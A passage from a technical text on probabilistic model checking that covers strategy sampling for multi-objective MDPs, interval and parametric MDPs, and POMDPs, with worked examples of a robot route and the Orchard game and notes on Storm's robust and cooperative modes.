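D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling*, sample policies to approximate the Pareto curve for several objectives. They first look for promising policies, then evaluate those with fresh runs, because a policy may have done well in the first runs by chance. They also divide the permitted error probability among all the confidence intervals, because if 100 policies each had a separate 95% interval, about five of the intervals could be wrong.

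The result is a set of combinations that, with the stated confidence, some policy can achieve. The search can't give a corresponding outer bound in finite time, because it may have missed a better policy. Sampling policies can therefore show that some policy meets a requirement, or that not every policy does, but it can't prove that every policy is safe. A model with 33 independent two-way choices has more policies than there are 32-bit numbers, and each experiment tried fewer than 10,000.

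The method is fast, but the quality of its results varies widely. On a treasure-hunting model with 26 million states, sampling took less than 30 seconds, while Storm exceeded a one-hour limit. The sampled values had to be scaled by a factor of between 1.7 and 3.1 to cover the true curve. On a Mars rover model with 1.4 million states, sampling took less than ten seconds and Storm took 1.3 minutes, but the sampled values had to be scaled by a factor of between 15 and 44. The true curve is unknown for the largest models, which had an estimated 2.7 billion states.

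The DKW bounds for CVaR and quantiles apply to each sampled policy in the same way. They can show that some policy meets a limit, but not that a policy is the best one.

### Probabilities known only within a range

If the road was blocked on 20 of 200 trips, the 95% confidence interval for the true probability of a blockage is about 0.06 to 0.15. An interval MDP replaces each exact probability with such a range. It describes all MDPs whose probabilities lie within the ranges and add up to 1 for each action.

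The pessimistic reading assumes the probabilities that are worst for the policy. For the Orchard game, Volk and colleagues let the probability of each face of the die range from 5/36 to 7/36 instead of fixing it at 1/6. The best winning probability was 0.6314 with a fair die, 0.4315 in the pessimistic reading and 0.7961 in the optimistic one. This small change to the die affects the winning probability much more than how the players choose their fruit.

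To find the worst probabilities in a state, the checker gives each outcome its minimum probability, then assigns the rest to the worst outcomes first, up to their maximum. For the die, the minimums add up to 30/36, so the three outcomes that are worst for the players, such as the raven or a fruit whose tree is empty, get 7/36 each, and the other three get 5/36 each. The checker repeats this in every pass of value iteration.

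Storm's names for the two readings can mislead anyone checking a safety limit. In `ROBUST` mode, Storm selects the probabilities that are worst for the policy's objective. A `Pmax` query for harm finds the policy that maximizes the probability of harm, so `ROBUST` mode selects the probabilities that minimize it and returns the lower value, which would be 0.06 for the robot. To verify a limit for every policy, the user needs `COOPERATIVE` mode, which returns 0.15.

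For such universal limits, an ordinary MDP is enough. The modeller replaces the risky action with one action for each end of the range:

```
[risky_low]  s=0 -> 0.94:(s'=1) + 0.06:(s'=2);
[risky_high] s=0 -> 0.85:(s'=1) + 0.15:(s'=2);
```

Choosing randomly between the two actions produces every probability in between, so a limit that holds under every policy of the new model holds for every probability in the range. All the earlier methods for universal queries apply, including quantiles and the CVaR encoding with its sound bounds. With a threshold of 5, the expected excess is 5 on the safe route and at most 0.15 × 35 = 5.25 on the risky one, so the CVaR at level 0.8 is at most 5 + 5.25 / 0.2 = 31.25. When the probability was exactly 0.1, the lowest bound from a whole-number threshold was 23.5, at a threshold of 7.

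This encoding works best when each action has few outcomes. The die already needs 20 actions, one for each way to choose the three likelier faces. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an action with 21 outcomes would need almost 3.9 million actions.

An existential query asks whether some policy meets a limit whatever the probabilities are. The policy is chosen to meet the limit and the probabilities are chosen to break it, so the problem is a game and the trick with extra actions fails. In principle, a cost counter can still turn a cost budget into a pessimistic reachability query, and a CVaR limit with a fixed threshold into a pessimistic expected-cost query. The answer is sound if the interval solver is. There seems to be no published algorithm specifically for quantiles or CVaR on interval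 MDPs, although one may exist.

Storm's support for probability intervals is still developing, and version 1.13.0 added exact intervals to the Python interface. Volk and colleagues demonstrate the interval support on a reachability probability. The true probabilities can be interpreted as unknown but fixed, or as able to change at every step. They note that the two interpretations agree for reachability probabilities and expected costs. For quantities that depend on the cost so far, letting the probabilities change can give a worse value, so the resulting bounds are also valid for fixed probabilities but may be too cautious.

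Bahmani and colleagues extend the checking of interval MDPs to all properties in linear temporal logic (LTL). If every possible transition has a minimum probability above zero, the graph of possible moves is fixed, and the checker can use the same automata and graph searches as for an ordinary MDP. If a possible transition has a minimum of zero, the worst case may remove it altogether, and the checker needs a more restrictive kind of automaton.

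They give two algorithms for models with a fixed graph. One is a form of value iteration that returns a valid lower bound on the probability that the best policy can guarantee. The other is exact apart from rounding. It starts with arbitrary probabilities from the ranges, computes the best policy for them by linear programming, replaces the probabilities with the worst ones for the resulting values, and repeats these last two steps until nothing changes. The test models of a drone and a space shuttle had at most 7,200 states but up to 14.9 million transitions. The algorithms cover probabilities but not costs.

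### Unknown parameters

An interval MDP allows the die's bias to differ from state to state, while a real loaded die has the same bias throughout the game. The range from 0.43 to 0.80 may therefore be too wide. A parametric model avoids this by using the same symbol wherever the same unknown probability occurs.

For the robot, the expected cost of the risky route is 4 + 36q, so it meets a limit of 8 exactly when q is at most 1/9. Storm can compute such formulas for Markov chains, but they grow quickly. Volk and colleagues report that the formula for a simplified Orchard game with 90 states is already very large. Without computing the formula, Storm can check whether a limit holds throughout a region of parameter values, or divide the parameter space into regions that meet the limit and regions that violate it.

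Chi, Turrini and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs*, look for violations of several requirements by sampling parameter values. They run a model checker at each sampled value, fit a polynomial to the results and record its largest error λ. With m coefficients and

ℓ ≥ (2/ε) · ( ln(1/η) + m + 1 )

samples, the polynomial is wrong by more than λ on at most a fraction ε of the parameter distribution, with confidence 1 − η. For two parameters and a quadratic polynomial, m is 6, so ε = 0.01 and 95% confidence take 2,000 model-checking runs. Any value at which the polynomial comes within λ of violating the limit counts as suspect.

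They also calculate how many random tests it takes to find the violations. If a suspect region has probability 0.01, then 299 random tests will all miss it with probability about 0.05. One test can expose several violations when the regions overlap.

The guarantee may not cover a fraction ε of parameter values, and the real system could have one of those values. In their experiments, Chi and colleagues also replaced the certified polynomials with a variant that fits better but lacks the theorem's guarantee. They checked this variant with independent samples.

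Their requirements concern probabilities and expected costs, but the theorem allows any quantity that a checker can compute at a sampled value, so it would also cover CVaR. It is less useful for VaR, because VaR can jump from 4 to 40 at a single value of q, and any polynomial has a large error there.

### Hidden states

In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the policy can choose actions based on the whole history of observations and past actions, but not on the state itself. Several states may share the same observation.

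Suppose the road is already clear or blocked when the robot chooses its route, and a sensor reports the road's state with 80% accuracy. If the sensor reports a blocked road, the probability that it is blocked rises from 0.1 to 0.08 / 0.26 = 0.31. The risky route then has an expected cost of 15.1, so the robot should take the safe route, which costs 10. If the sensor reports a clear road, the probability falls to 0.027, and the risky route's expected cost is only about 5. Following the sensor gives an overall expected cost of 6.28. A robot that could see the road would achieve 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.6. An ordinary MDP analysis would return 4.6 because it assumes the robot can see the road, but this robot cannot achieve that value.

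The robot's belief is the set of probabilities it assigns to the hidden states. Treating each belief as a state gives an ordinary MDP, but often one with infinitely many states, because every new observation can lead to a new belief.

In an ordinary MDP, the checker can limit its search to finitely many memoryless policies, but in a POMDP there is no general limit on how much of the past a good policy has to remember. As a result, no algorithm can decide for every POMDP whether some policy reaches a goal with more than a given probability (the problem is undecidable). This is true even if the policy observes nothing and chooses its sequence of actions in advance. With a fixed deadline, an exact answer is possible because there are only finitely many histories, but the number of histories grows exponentially with the deadline.

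If a property has no deadline, a checker can explore part of the belief model and bound the rest from above and below. For a winning probability, it gets an upper bound by assuming that the state is fully visible from the unexplored beliefs onwards, and a lower bound from any simple policy that uses only observations. Further exploration can narrow the gap between the bounds, but there is no general way to tell how much is needed.

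Storm returns such a pair of bounds. When the players in the Orchard game can't see how much fruit is left, both bounds are 0.6314, the same as in the original game, because the players can keep count. In a variant where somebody secretly steals fruit before the game starts, the best winning probability is 0.6599, compared with 0.6657 for players who can see the trees. Volk and colleagues report that the calculation takes much longer than it does for the ordinary MDP.

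Limits that must hold under every policy are easier to verify. Every policy that uses only observations is also a policy of the fully observable MDP. If the probability of harm, the VaR or the CVaR stays below a limit under every policy of that MDP, it also stays below the limit in the POMDP. This check is sound but may be too cautious, because the MDP also allows policies that use hidden information.

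The earlier algorithms can also compute quantiles and CVaR for a specific controller with finite memory, because combining the controller with the POMDP gives a Markov chain.

Finding the lowest VaR or CVaR that an observation-based policy can achieve in a POMDP is undecidable in general, because both problems include deciding whether a policy can keep the probability of harm below a limit, which is itself undecidable. A checker can still compute an upper bound on the lowest CVaR by adding a cost counter to the POMDP and bounding the smallest expected amount by which the cost exceeds a chosen threshold. If the robot can't observe its own costs, the counter must be hidden from it too.
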